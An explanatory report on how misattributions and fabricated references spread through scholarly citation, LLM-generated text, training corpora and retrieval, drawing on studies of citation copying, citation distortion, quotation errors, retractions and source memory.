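# How confident misattributions propagate through AI-generated and AI-trained text

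## What a false attribution is and how it passes from text to text

A misattribution credits a claim, quotation or finding to a source that did not make it or does not exist. It can be a footnote citing a paper that nobody wrote, or a quotation credited to a statesman who never said it. Readers use attributions to check statements, and scholars use them to give credit. A misattribution undermines both uses, but it looks the same on the page as a correct attribution.

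People made these errors long before computers wrote prose. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made them faster to produce, because an LLM can write a well-formed reference in a second or two. Many of these references get published. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that about 147,000 references to non-existent works appeared across four collections of research papers in 2025. Developers often train later models on the same kind of text, and search tools feed it to models already in use. Another model could therefore repeat a false attribution that published papers now appear to support. Whether and how often this happens depends on a chain of steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

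### Five forms of misattribution

Some misattributions take more work to catch than others. Suppose a researcher, Ines Okafor-Lund, published a paper in 2016, "Reaction Times after Night Shifts", reporting that nurses on one hospital ward "may" respond more slowly after four nights in a row. The researcher, the paper and the five examples based on them are invented.

The simplest case is a fabricated reference, which cites a work that does not exist. The librarian Aaron Tay calls this a "ghost reference" in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025); computer scientists mostly call it a "hallucinated citation".

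> Invented example: "Okafor-Lund, I. (2018). Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams." Okafor-Lund never wrote such a paper.

A catalogue search will usually expose a fabricated reference, but finding no record doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist, because catalogues miss print-only books and small journals. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, therefore counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches found no record of the work and the entry contained details that were verifiably false.

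A reference can also point at a real work and get its details wrong.

> Invented example: "Okafor-Lund and Petrescu (2017), Reaction Times after Night Shifts." The paper had one author and came out in 2016.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into those of title, authorship and "metadata", which covers the journal or conference, the year, and the identifier that links to the work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes a more deceptive variant, "identifier hijacking", in which the link works but opens a different paper from the one cited. A reader who clicks and sees a real paper may not check further. A wrong author list credits a finding to the wrong people, but a wrong page number is not strictly a misattribution.

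The line between false attribution and fabrication is unclear. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats inventing a paper and corrupting a real one as distinct failures, but a citation can also pair a real author with a title that author never used. Ansari classifies this as partial corruption. Zhao and colleagues, who look for non-existent titles, would count it as non-existent.

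In a quotation error the work exists and the reference is accurate, but the work does not support the claim.

> Invented example: "Night shifts double the rate of prescribing errors (Okafor-Lund, 2016)." The paper measured reaction times and contains nothing about prescribing.

When a text cites a real paper for a claim the paper does not make, only someone who opens the paper will notice. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, distinguish such errors from misspelt names and wrong page references, and grade them by severity. Their example of a major error is the claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, cited to sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim standing, as when a writer refers to "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40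 patients. Many researchers in this field also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding it only reports from another study, because readers will not find the data there and the people who produced the data lose the credit. Zhao and colleagues consider citing real works for claims those works do not make both more common and harder to detect than inventing titles.

Then there are quotations and ideas that go to the wrong person.

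> Invented example: "As Florence Nightingale put it, a tired nurse is a slow nurse." The line is Okafor-Lund's.

False attributions tend to credit someone more famous than the real source. Nigel Rees, who edits books of quotations, coined "Churchillian drift" for the process by which a famous name replaces that of the person who actually said something; A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift* records the definition. A column in Yale Alumni Magazine calls these famous names "quotation magnets". Such quotations often come without a title or page number, so a doubter has nothing to look up and must show that, say, Churchill never said the words anywhere.

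Finally, a writer can cite a hedged claim as a settled one.

> Invented example: "Nurses respond more slowly after four nights in a row (Okafor-Lund, 2016)." The paper had "may", and one ward.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, gave the name "transmutation" to the process by which a hypothesis turns into a fact through citation alone. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, count even small changes as transmutation, including dropping the word "approximately" and reducing a range such as 30–40% to a single figure. A checker who opens the source will find the right subject and nearly the same sentence, and may well accept the claim.

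### How a model learns from text, and how it looks things up

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer assembles a training corpus, the text the model will learn from, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including one that ends at the opening bracket of a citation.

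*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this first stage, pretraining, as learning the distribution of language in a corpus that inevitably contains "errors and half-truths". A second stage, post-training, refines the model, for instance to answer questions. The model can reproduce some passages that appeared often in its training data, but neither stage gives it a record of where a given sentence came from.

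Whether a published misattribution can enter a model's training data depends on what the developer collects. The largest source is usually Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added every month. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, developers filter this archive and add code, books, Wikipedia and academic papers. They usually disclose only the outlines of the mix, but the developers of the open model Olmo 3 published theirs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a training mix of about 76% web pages and about 14% academic PDFs, which number nearly 84 million. Research papers are therefore ordinary training text, and so are their reference lists unless a filter removes them.

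The corpus ends at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and after training the parameters stay as they are. Retrieval gets around this by fetching documents at the time of a question, so that the model answers from them as well as from its training. The usual name for the technique comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), whose authors joined a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. In the standard design, which the survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes, the system first turns every document into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. When a question arrives, it finds the nearest passages and places them in front of the model along with the question. In symbols, with x for the question, d for a retrieved document and y for the answer:

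P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

The first factor on the right measures how well a document matches the question, and the second measures how likely the model is to give that answer once it has the document. Neither measures whether the document is true. A page that repeats a fabricated reference may match a question about that reference better than any other page on the web.

### What "confident" means

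A misattribution is confident, in the sense used here, when its wording shows no doubt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) study phrases that lower this confidence, such as "I think" or "it is likely", which they call epistemic markers. References have almost no room for such phrases, so a guessed reference looks as certain as a known one.

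The probability a model assigns internally to a claim can differ from how confidently it states the claim. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, distinguish internal certainty from linguistic assertiveness and point out that users normally perceive only the assertiveness.

Even researchers have difficulty measuring a model's internal confidence. A model gives each token a probability, but that doesn't show how likely a statement is to be true. After "Journal of", for example, the word "Medicine" is likely whether or not the article exists. Liu and Cohan therefore estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several more times and subtracting the share of new answers that contradict the original statement from 1. If 3 out of 10 new answers contradict the source that the model first named, its confidence in that source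 is 0.7. This method is limited for studying misattributions because it measures consistency, and a model that has learned a misattribution from its corpus may repeat it every time.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers 80% confidence, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, it is right 80% of the time. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size n_m:

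ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model names 100 sources. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% confidence to the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the sources, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong half the time if it reports 50% confidence. That number helps readers only if it affects the model's response, such as through wording that shows doubt or through abstention, where the model declines to answer or to name a source when it is unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies the same measure to the confidence readers themselves form, testing how well people can judge from an answer whether it is likely to be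 right.

### The chain

Suppose a model writes the fabricated reference, "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams", into a literature review that a doctoral student is drafting. The student, short of time, publishes the review with the reference in it. Two other authors like the sentence it supports and copy the reference without looking for the paper, a practice called citation copying.

Next, a database picks up the title. Tay explains that when Google Scholar's software finds a reference it cannot match to any document, it may create a stub record labelled "CITATION". The stub has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. Such records are useful for real books that exist only in print, but they also give an invented paper a catalogue entry and a citation count that can rise. The entry can then spread to library systems and reference managers. Later, a developer adds articles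 that cite the paper to a training corpus, or a search tool retrieves one of them, and a model gives the reference to another student.

Three papers now cite "Circadian Debt", and none of them has any data on the claim. Greenberg uses the word "amplification" to describe how a claim gains apparent support through citations to works that have no data on it. This happened here without anyone lying. Zhao and colleagues warn that such errors can compound both through reference lists that later authors build on and through open-access text that later models train on.

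The chain can also start with human error. Someone who half remembers a paper may credit it to the wrong author because of a failure of source monitoring, the mental process of judging where a memory came from. Tay stresses that typing errors and careless copying produced ghost references before chatbots existed.

A fabricated reference does not always spread through catalogues. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two open catalogues, appear not to create records for references they cannot match, so a tool that searches only their records should not find a stub record for it. But loose matching software may attach a garbled or fabricated reference to the wrong real paper, giving somebody false credit.

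### Two routes back into a model

A published misattribution can reach a later model through training or retrieval. Retrieval can pass the error to a user as soon as a search tool has indexed the page, and one page may be enough. Training takes longer because the page must be crawled and pass filtering, and the model must then be trained and released. The rest of the training corpus may also outweigh the false statement.

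Tay doubts that ghost references appear often enough in training data to influence what models write, but notes a lack of empirical work testing this idea. Ansari suspects that at least one fabricated reference did spread through training data, and proposes the name "contamination inheritance" for the mechanism.

The routes differ even more in how an error can be removed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* lists among the merits of an external index that people can inspect, revise and replace it. Once someone removes a bad page from the index, the next answer no longer draws on it, although every copy of the page must be removed too. With parameters alone, according to *Retro-li* (2024), updating knowledge is "difficult at best and virtually impossible at worst". When a journal corrects an article, models already trained on the old version do not change. Retrieval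 can also give the reader a link to follow. Parameters cannot, which is one reason for the interest in provenance, a record of where a text or claim came from and how it has changed.

The two routes can join. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a method in which a model first answers using retrieved documents, and an added memory then learns to reproduce the effect of those documents so that the system can later answer without the lookup. The memory could presumably also learn an error from a retrieved page, and deleting the page would then not remove the error. The routes also join, more simply, when someone publishes an answer that a model drew from a bad page and a developer trains a model on it. Training a model on text that includes the output of earlier models is called recursive training, and the loss of accuracy or variety that it can cause is called model collapse.

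### Which evidence bears on which link

No single method covers the whole chain of texts that repeat false attributions at scale. Tracing individual cases comes closest, since an investigator can follow one attribution from text to text, but one case is not enough to establish how common its path is.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a misattribution | Experiments that ask models for sources and check each one | How many of the errors survive a human editor |
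| A person publishes it | Audits that compare published references with catalogues | Which program, if any, wrote a particular reference |
| Others copy it | The record of human citation, including misprints that recur; memory experiments, for writers who rely on recall | Whether machine-written errors spread at the same rate |
| Databases index it | Inspection of catalogue records; traced cases | How many readers trust a bare record |
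| A later model learns it in training | Experiments that plant false statements in training text | Whether real errors recur often enough to have the same effect |
| A later model retrieves it | Tests that put false pages among the retrieved documents; traced cases | How often live search tools fetch such pages |
| The loop repeats | Simulations of recursive training and of retrieval from model-written text | Whether real corpora, with fresh human text in them, behave like the simulated ones |

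## What the human citation record shows about copied errors

A reference copied from another paper's list usually looks the same as one taken from the original, so nobody can count copied references directly. Misprints make some of them visible. If a paper starts on page 1181 but dozens of later papers cite it as starting on page 1118, their authors probably copied the reference from one another.

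In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used misprints to estimate how often scientists copy citations. Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless, which had 4,301 citations by late 2002. Of those, 196 had the wrong volume, page number or year. But these 196 contained only 45 different errors, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

### Estimating how many citers copy

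Let T be the number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. Somebody made each distinct misprint for the first time, and the other T − D citers repeated an error that was already in print. Simkin and Roychowdhury begin by giving the originators the benefit of the doubt, assuming that they took the details from the paper itself. The share of citers who consulted the original, R, is then

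R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

The assumption is generous, since people also make typing errors while copying, but the estimate doesn't depend on it. Misprints make copied citations traceable, and the average misprint in this sample spread to (T − D) / D = 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4 further citations. Copiers don't know which references are wrong, so they should copy correct ones about as often. If each citation taken from the original leads to 3.4 copies, one citation in 4.4 comes from the original, which again gives 0.23.

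To follow how the errors accumulate, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model in which citers arrive one at a time. Each new citer comes across the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work. With probability R, the citer takes the details from the original; otherwise the citer copies them from the citing paper. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. If N papers have cited the work so far and T of them got it wrong, the next citation will be wrong with probability

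M + (1 − R)(1 − M) · T/N

M is the chance of a new misprint. The rest is the chance that the citer copies, makes no new slip, and happens to copy a reference that was already wrong. As citations pile up, the share of wrong ones settles at the level where new citations are wrong exactly as often as existing ones. Setting the expression equal to T/N gives this steady state:

T/N = M / (R + M − RM)

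For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, M is about 1% (45 new misprints in 4,301 citations), and solving for R gives 0.22. Correcting for the finite number of citations lowers R to 0.17.

Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the exercise for twelve celebrated papers, eleven of them in physics journals. The steady-state formula gave values of R from 11% to 58%. Luck matters a great deal when a misprint has just appeared, and their simulations show that this spread is compatible with a single value of 20% for all twelve papers. Pooling the papers on the assumption that they share one value of R gave a median of 18%, with a 95% probability that R is below 34%. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they give 70–90% as the share of scientific citations that are copied, which corresponds to 10–30% of citers going to the original.

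### What the misprints do not settle

*Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury's first report, put the finding more provocatively, saying that only about 20% of citers had read the original. Misprints can't prove that, because someone can read a paper carefully and, months later, paste the reference from another author's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare, because before the internet it took about as much effort to copy a reference as to type it from the paper. But they concede in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* that non-reading "can not be rigorously proved". Their definition of a reader can also overcount readers, since it includes anyone who took the details from a trusted database without opening the paper. R measures where the details of a reference came from, which is only loosely related to reading.

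A bigger problem is that the sample includes only very famous papers, because misprints are too uncommon for other papers to have enough to analyse. Physicists may well know a famous result from textbooks and see no need to look it up. Simkin and Roychowdhury expect less copying for obscure papers, because a larger share of citers will have found the paper directly rather than through a reference list. By their formula, about four in ten citers of a paper with ten citations consulted it. The average over citations to papers in one physics journal, *Physical Review D*, is about one in three. Copying would still account for most citations, but a smaller share than for famous papers.

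Critics have also offered explanations for repeated misprints that don't involve copying from strangers. Some slips, such as swapping two digits, are more likely than others, so two people might make the same one independently. But Simkin and Roychowdhury count over fifty likely slips for a typical reference, and an error with a 1-in-50 chance should appear about 4 times among 196 misprints, whereas one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors also repeat their own mistakes from paper to paper. Removing the 39 repeats that share an author raises the simple estimate of R from 23% to 29%. The citation database also introduced some errors. Of 88 misprinted citations that Simkin and Roychowdhury checked against the original articles, 16 were correct there. These corrections change the estimate somewhat, but so many repeats of one error are hard to explain without a lot of copying.

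They also found that misprints can create records of papers that don't exist. An early version of their work described a physics dataset as containing over 24,000 papers. When they cleaned the data, they found that 5,735 of the 24,295 entries were misprinted citations of other papers. These non-existent papers had about three citations each on average. Typing errors alone produced them, because the indexing software treated misprinted citations as new works.

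Copying also makes citation counts harder to interpret. In the same dataset, 44 of roughly 18,500 papers had at least 500 citations. If every citation were equally likely to go to any paper, the odds of one paper reaching 500 would be about 1 in 10^500. Simkin and Roychowdhury then modeled scientists who each pick five papers at random, cite them, and copy each of their references with a probability of 14%. The odds became 1 in 420, which predicts the 44 papers almost exactly. This shows that a paper can be highly cited without many people independently judging it worth citing, but it doesn't show that quality is irrelevant, because the five papers and the 14% were chosen to fit the data.

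The misprint studies are good evidence that writers pass on references they have not checked, but much weaker evidence about how fast a reference to a non-existent work would spread. A misprinted reference is to a real paper that a reader can usually still find, so a writer who checks it can correct the error and cite the paper. A writer who looks for a fabricated reference, like those that auditors now find in published papers, will find nothing, so checking should stop that writer from citing it at all.

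### Why copied errors build up slowly

The same model can show what would happen if writers made more errors or checked fewer originals. The steady state is a poor guide here, because it describes a paper with an unlimited number of citations. For a finite number N, Simkin and Roychowdhury derive

T/N = (M / x) · (1 − 1/N^x), where x = R + M − RM

The table applies both formulas to values of M and R chosen for illustration. Simkin and Roychowdhury did not publish these results.

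| New misprints (M) | Citers who use the original (R) | Wrong citations in the long run | Wrong citations after 4,301 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 16.8% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 20% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 8.0% |

In the long run, cutting the share of citers who consult the original from 20% to 5% more than triples the share of wrong citations. After 4,301 citations, however, the same cut raises that share only from 4.0% to 6.6%, and doubling the rate of new misprints raises it more. Even if nobody consulted the original, 92% of these citations would still be right.

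People who copy a reference from another paper's bibliography can spread only errors that already exist. A paper's first citations are nearly all correct, so early copiers mostly copy correct references, and later copiers mostly find those. If 20% of citers take the reference from the original paper, the share of citations with errors gets halfway to its long-run level within a few dozen citations. If only 5% do, getting halfway takes more than 100,000 citations, which hardly any paper receives.

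A rise in new errors shows up immediately, but a fall in checking may not show up for years. If auditors find few copies of a recently fabricated reference, that is not good evidence that writers are checking their sources, because copies may not have had time to appear.

The model also assumes that citers copy from a random earlier paper. Real writers presumably prefer recent papers and well-known reviews, so an error in one influential review could spread much faster than the model predicts. Citations of a disputed claim about muscle disease illustrate how much a single review can matter.

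### When the claim is copied along with the reference

Writers can copy another paper's account of what a source says, as well as the page number it cites. Simkin and Roychowdhury recount a case that Hoerman and Nowicke discovered. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and also quoted the passage. Six of the seven repeated all three distortions, so their quotations almost certainly did not come from Ortega's book.

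Greenberg, a neurologist, traced how a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, spread through the literature. The claim was that in this disease muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that made a statement on the subject, along with the 675 citations used to support those statements. He then mapped the papers as points and the citations as arrows between them. The resulting network contained 220,553 chains of citations, or paths, supporting the claim.

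The number of citation paths is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while supportive paths grew 777-fold. The disputed evidence came from only ten papers that reported their own data.

Four of the ten papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to the group. The six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. In three of the neglected papers, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven had five affected fibres or fewer, where a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more of the neglected papers came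 from the same laboratory as the four popular ones, which suggests that citers were avoiding the result rather than the people who reported it.

The claim then spread mostly through reviews. Greenberg found that 63% of all citation paths ran through a single review article, which contained no data on the claim, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. These reviews led later authors to the supportive experiments and away from the others, so anyone who relied on them might never have learned that contrary data existed.

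To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every paper that made a supportive statement also cited the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became "authorities", a status he computed from the pattern of links, much as search engines rank web pages. The simulation shows that selective citing was enough to produce the lopsided network, but not what scientists would have concluded from the extra citations.

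Greenberg's third term, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact through citation. The clearest example began when some researchers suggested that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear in the muscle. Twenty-seven papers repeated this as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. In a case of transmutation, one of them stated it as fact but cited a paper that had said only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Of the 37 citations supporting the statement about timing, nine were what Greenberg calls dead-end citations, because they led to papers that did not mention timing.

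Citation diversion, another form of invention, means citing real content but changing what it implies. One study found none of the precursor protein or β amyloid in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Authors also cited conference abstracts as though they were full papers, which made unreviewed results look peer reviewed.

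The distortions also appeared in funding applications. Greenberg obtained nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that discussed the claim, and found citation bias or invention in eight of them.

Greenberg did no experiments on muscle and did not try to establish whether the claim was true. He also studied only one claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so we can't infer from his study how common this pattern is in medicine. There is at least one similar case. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same kind of network around an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The network covers 51 follow-up studies and the colorectal cancer papers they cite, and it contains only two citations to an article that questioned whether the operation works. The review uses the word "believers" and is hardly neutral about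 the operation, but the citation count doesn't depend on that view.

### Two numbers about irrigation

Puy and colleagues applied Greenberg's approach to a much larger network outside medicine. They studied two statistics that often open papers on food and water: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They gathered 3,693 documents, published between 1966 and 2024, that made one of these claims or were cited for making it.

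Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the two numbers contained original data. Around 80% of citation paths for the crop figure, and 60% for the water figure, ended without support. Half of those paths ended in documents that gave the number without data or a source, and the other half in documents that did not contain it. For example, at least six documents cited the United Nations' 2014 *World Water Development Report* for the 40% figure, which does not appear in it. A further 11% of paths ended in documents that Puy and colleagues could not obtain, so the real share of unsupported paths may be higher.

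The search for an origin was not very successful either. The earliest primary source in the network for the 40% figure was a forecast by L'vovich, who calculated that irrigated land would have to supply 40% of all grain by 2000. Only one document in the network cites L'vovich, and Puy and colleagues think the grain forecast probably did little to spread the number as a claim about all crops.

At the scale of the irrigation literature, transmutation was only slightly more common than its reverse. A hedged number became a firm one in 9% of citation paths, and a firm number acquired a hedge that its source did not have in about 8%. Writers seem to have been careless about the strength of a claim in both directions, rather than steadily hardening claims through repetition, as Greenberg's example could suggest.

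Some documents also kept the 70% figure but changed what it measured, from water *withdrawn* to water *consumed*. Much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, where others can use it, while consumed water is no longer available.

But a badly cited number can still be right. Puy and colleagues recalculated both shares from the available models and datasets. For water, the result was between 45% and 90%, so 70% is a reasonable figure presented with far too much precision. For wheat and maize, the two grains they used to test the crop claim, irrigation's share was between 18% and 50%, and 80% of their simulations came out below 40%. The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and nearly all the values are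 imputed and have been carried forward since 1995. So even citation paths that reach data can lead to data that don't support a global claim.

### How common quotation errors are

Greenberg and Puy's group each followed a single claim, which helps show how distortion works but gives a poor estimate of how often it happens. To estimate frequency, researchers compare a sample of citations with their sources. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 such studies from medicine, covering 32,074 quotations, and found a pooled error rate of 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source seriously fails to support the claim, made up 8.0% of all quotations.

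Error rates vary widely around these averages. Baethge and Jergas calculate that the true rate in a new, comparable study could plausibly lie between 5% and 46%. Some of this variation must come from differences between journals and fields, and some probably comes from how strict the checkers were, since there is no agreed standard for what counts as a quotation error. Within the studies that reported it, agreement between checkers was good.

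The rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), the same team's earlier meta-analysis, reported a higher rate of 25.4% because it used a smaller denominator. Papers often cite the same reference several times, but many of the underlying studies reported only how many references they had checked. The newer analysis estimates the number of quotations in those studies. Applied to the 28 older studies, the new method gives 17.0%, almost the same as the current figure.

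The studies covered quotations published between 1984 and 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all of these errors are human. Baethge and Jergas say their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI. This makes the estimate a useful baseline, at least for medicine. A language model that misquoted one source in ten would make fewer errors than the authors in this sample.

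A sample of this kind can't show how many of the errors were copied. Some copying is hinted at by the 5.3% of quotations that cited a work for a finding it had only reported from another source, since their authors had at least stopped at an intermediate source. The other errors could be new misreadings or repeats of an earlier paper's mistake, and nobody can tell which without tracing each one.

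### What happens after a correction

Copying errors would matter less if people corrected them quickly. Quotation errors rarely receive a public correction, so the best evidence comes from retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper. Later citations of a retracted paper show whether a clear public warning reaches the people who write later papers. These citations are not misattributions, since the retracted paper may well say what the citer claims.

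Retraction does reduce citations. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. One year after retraction they received 0.66 times as many, and two years after, 0.47 times as many, which was still about two citations each that year. Among biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023, roughly one in 200 cites a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year.

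*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reaches a gloomier conclusion about papers on microRNAs, small molecules that researchers study as signs of disease. About 30% of the retracted articles with citations had more citations after retraction than before. But the study had no comparison papers, and an article retracted within a year of publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand. It can gain more citations after retraction than before and still gain far fewer than it would have without the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi's matched comparison is the better guide to the effect of the retraction notice.

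Authors who cite retracted papers seldom mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors acknowledge famous retractions more often. Hsiao and Schneider quote an earlier count for Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, which the journal partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. The share of citations that mentioned a retraction rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018. Publicity seems to have alerted authors who would probably have missed a notice on the journal's website.

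Studies agree less on how far a retracted result spreads once authors stop citing the paper itself. van der Vet and Nijveen (2016), in *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, mapped all 1,626 articles connected by citation to one retracted *Nature* paper on cell death. Most of the 57 that cited it directly simply repeated its finding. Among the articles connected only through other papers, a keyword search picked out ten that might have used the result, but van der Vet and Nijveen found no trace of it in any of them. By contrast, in a case Hsiao and Schneider describe, 161 articles cited papers that had cited a retracted study, and 23 of the 161 relied on the study's information without citing it.

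These are single cases, so the disagreement may not mean much. Van der Vet and Nijveen suggest that the fame of a *Nature* paper helped in their case, because anyone who wanted to use the result would cite it directly. They suspect that results from obscure journals spread more slowly but lose the link to their source more easily. If so, an obscure error would be harder to correct, because a search for citations of the original would not find papers that had copied the error from other papers.

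In medicine, the consequences can affect patients. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included them in their calculations. The team repeated 3,902 of the reviews' analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the estimated effect changed in 8.4% of these analyses, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. Reviews whose conclusions changed substantially had contributed evidence to 157 guideline documents. Few reviews seem to be corrected after a retraction; *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* quotes an earlier finding that only 5% were.

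A retraction is about the strongest warning in scholarly publishing. It comes with a dated notice that databases can display next to the paper. A quotation error usually gets no such notice. A fabricated reference can't get one because there is no paper to retract, so each work that cites it has to be corrected separately. False attributions therefore probably survive longer than retracted findings, although none of these studies measured that.

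### Intent and belief

A citation link records that one document refers to another. The link is the same whether the author studied the source, copied the reference, or cited the source for a claim they knew it didn't contain. Simkin and Roychowdhury can estimate what share of citers copied, but they can identify an individual copier only if that person copied a misprint.

Researchers learn more by reading the text around a citation, but they still have to guess why an author made the error. Greenberg allows that inventions may be deliberate or negligent, and the citation network looks the same either way. Baethge and Jergas point out that an author can misread a source, or revise a paragraph and forget to update the references. The retraction studies have a similar gap. Van der Vet and Nijveen note that a researcher who cites a retracted paper may be working from a copy saved before the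 journal withdrew it.

Belief is also hard to observe in citation records. Greenberg treats a paper's authority in the network as a measure of what the community believes, which is a reasonable shortcut when hundreds of papers assert the same thing. But Puy and colleagues found that the irrigation figures usually appear in the first lines of an introduction, to show that the topic matters. An author can write such a sentence because other papers in the field begin that way, without considering whether 40% is right. Bibliographic records don't show what an author remembered either. Someone who recalls a finding correctly but credits it to the wrong paper makes the same quotation error as someone who never opened the paper.

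## How people lose or invent the source of what they remember

Citation records can't show how often writers remember a finding but credit it to the wrong paper, so the best evidence on this mistake comes from psychology experiments. Because these mostly use names, product claims and household objects rather than scholarly references, they show how people lose track of sources but not how often authors do.

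### Memories have no source label

In 1993 Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the source-monitoring framework, which much of the later research uses. According to this framework, memories have no label recording their source, so people infer it from other things they remember, such as what the page looked like, where they were, how they felt, or how much mental effort the thought took. Someone who remembers struggling with a calculation, for example, can reasonably conclude that they worked out the answer themselves.

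When those details are missing, or too similar across sources, people rely on rougher clues, such as plausibility or fluency (how easily something reads or comes to mind). Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, give the example of someone who credits a remembered claim to a left-wing newspaper because it matches the newspaper's politics. This usually works, since left-wing newspapers print more left-wing opinions, but it fails when a source publishes something unusual for it.

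Suppose a student remembers that nurses respond more slowly after four nights in a row, the finding of the invented Okafor-Lund paper, but not who reported it. The student knows of a famous sleep researcher who writes about shift work, and that name seems right. The student's memory of the finding is fine, and the wrong name may not feel like a guess at all. (Language models keep no source labels either, but that doesn't mean their errors have the same cause.)

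### Separating memory from guessing

A raw score on a test of source memory includes lucky guesses. To remove them, psychologists use a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and gives each step a probability. A person first recognises an item, or doesn't. Someone who recognises it then remembers its source with probability d. Someone who recognises the item but has forgotten the source guesses, and picks the correct source with probability g. So for a recognised item:

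P(correct source) = d + (1 − d) · g

If there are two possible sources and people guess evenly between them, g is 0.5. Someone who remembers 40% of the sources will then name the right one 70% of the time, because they will guess correctly on half of the other 60%. The full model also allows for people who don't recognise an item but guess that they have seen it. Researchers mix in new items to help estimate guessing, since nobody can remember the source of something they have never seen.

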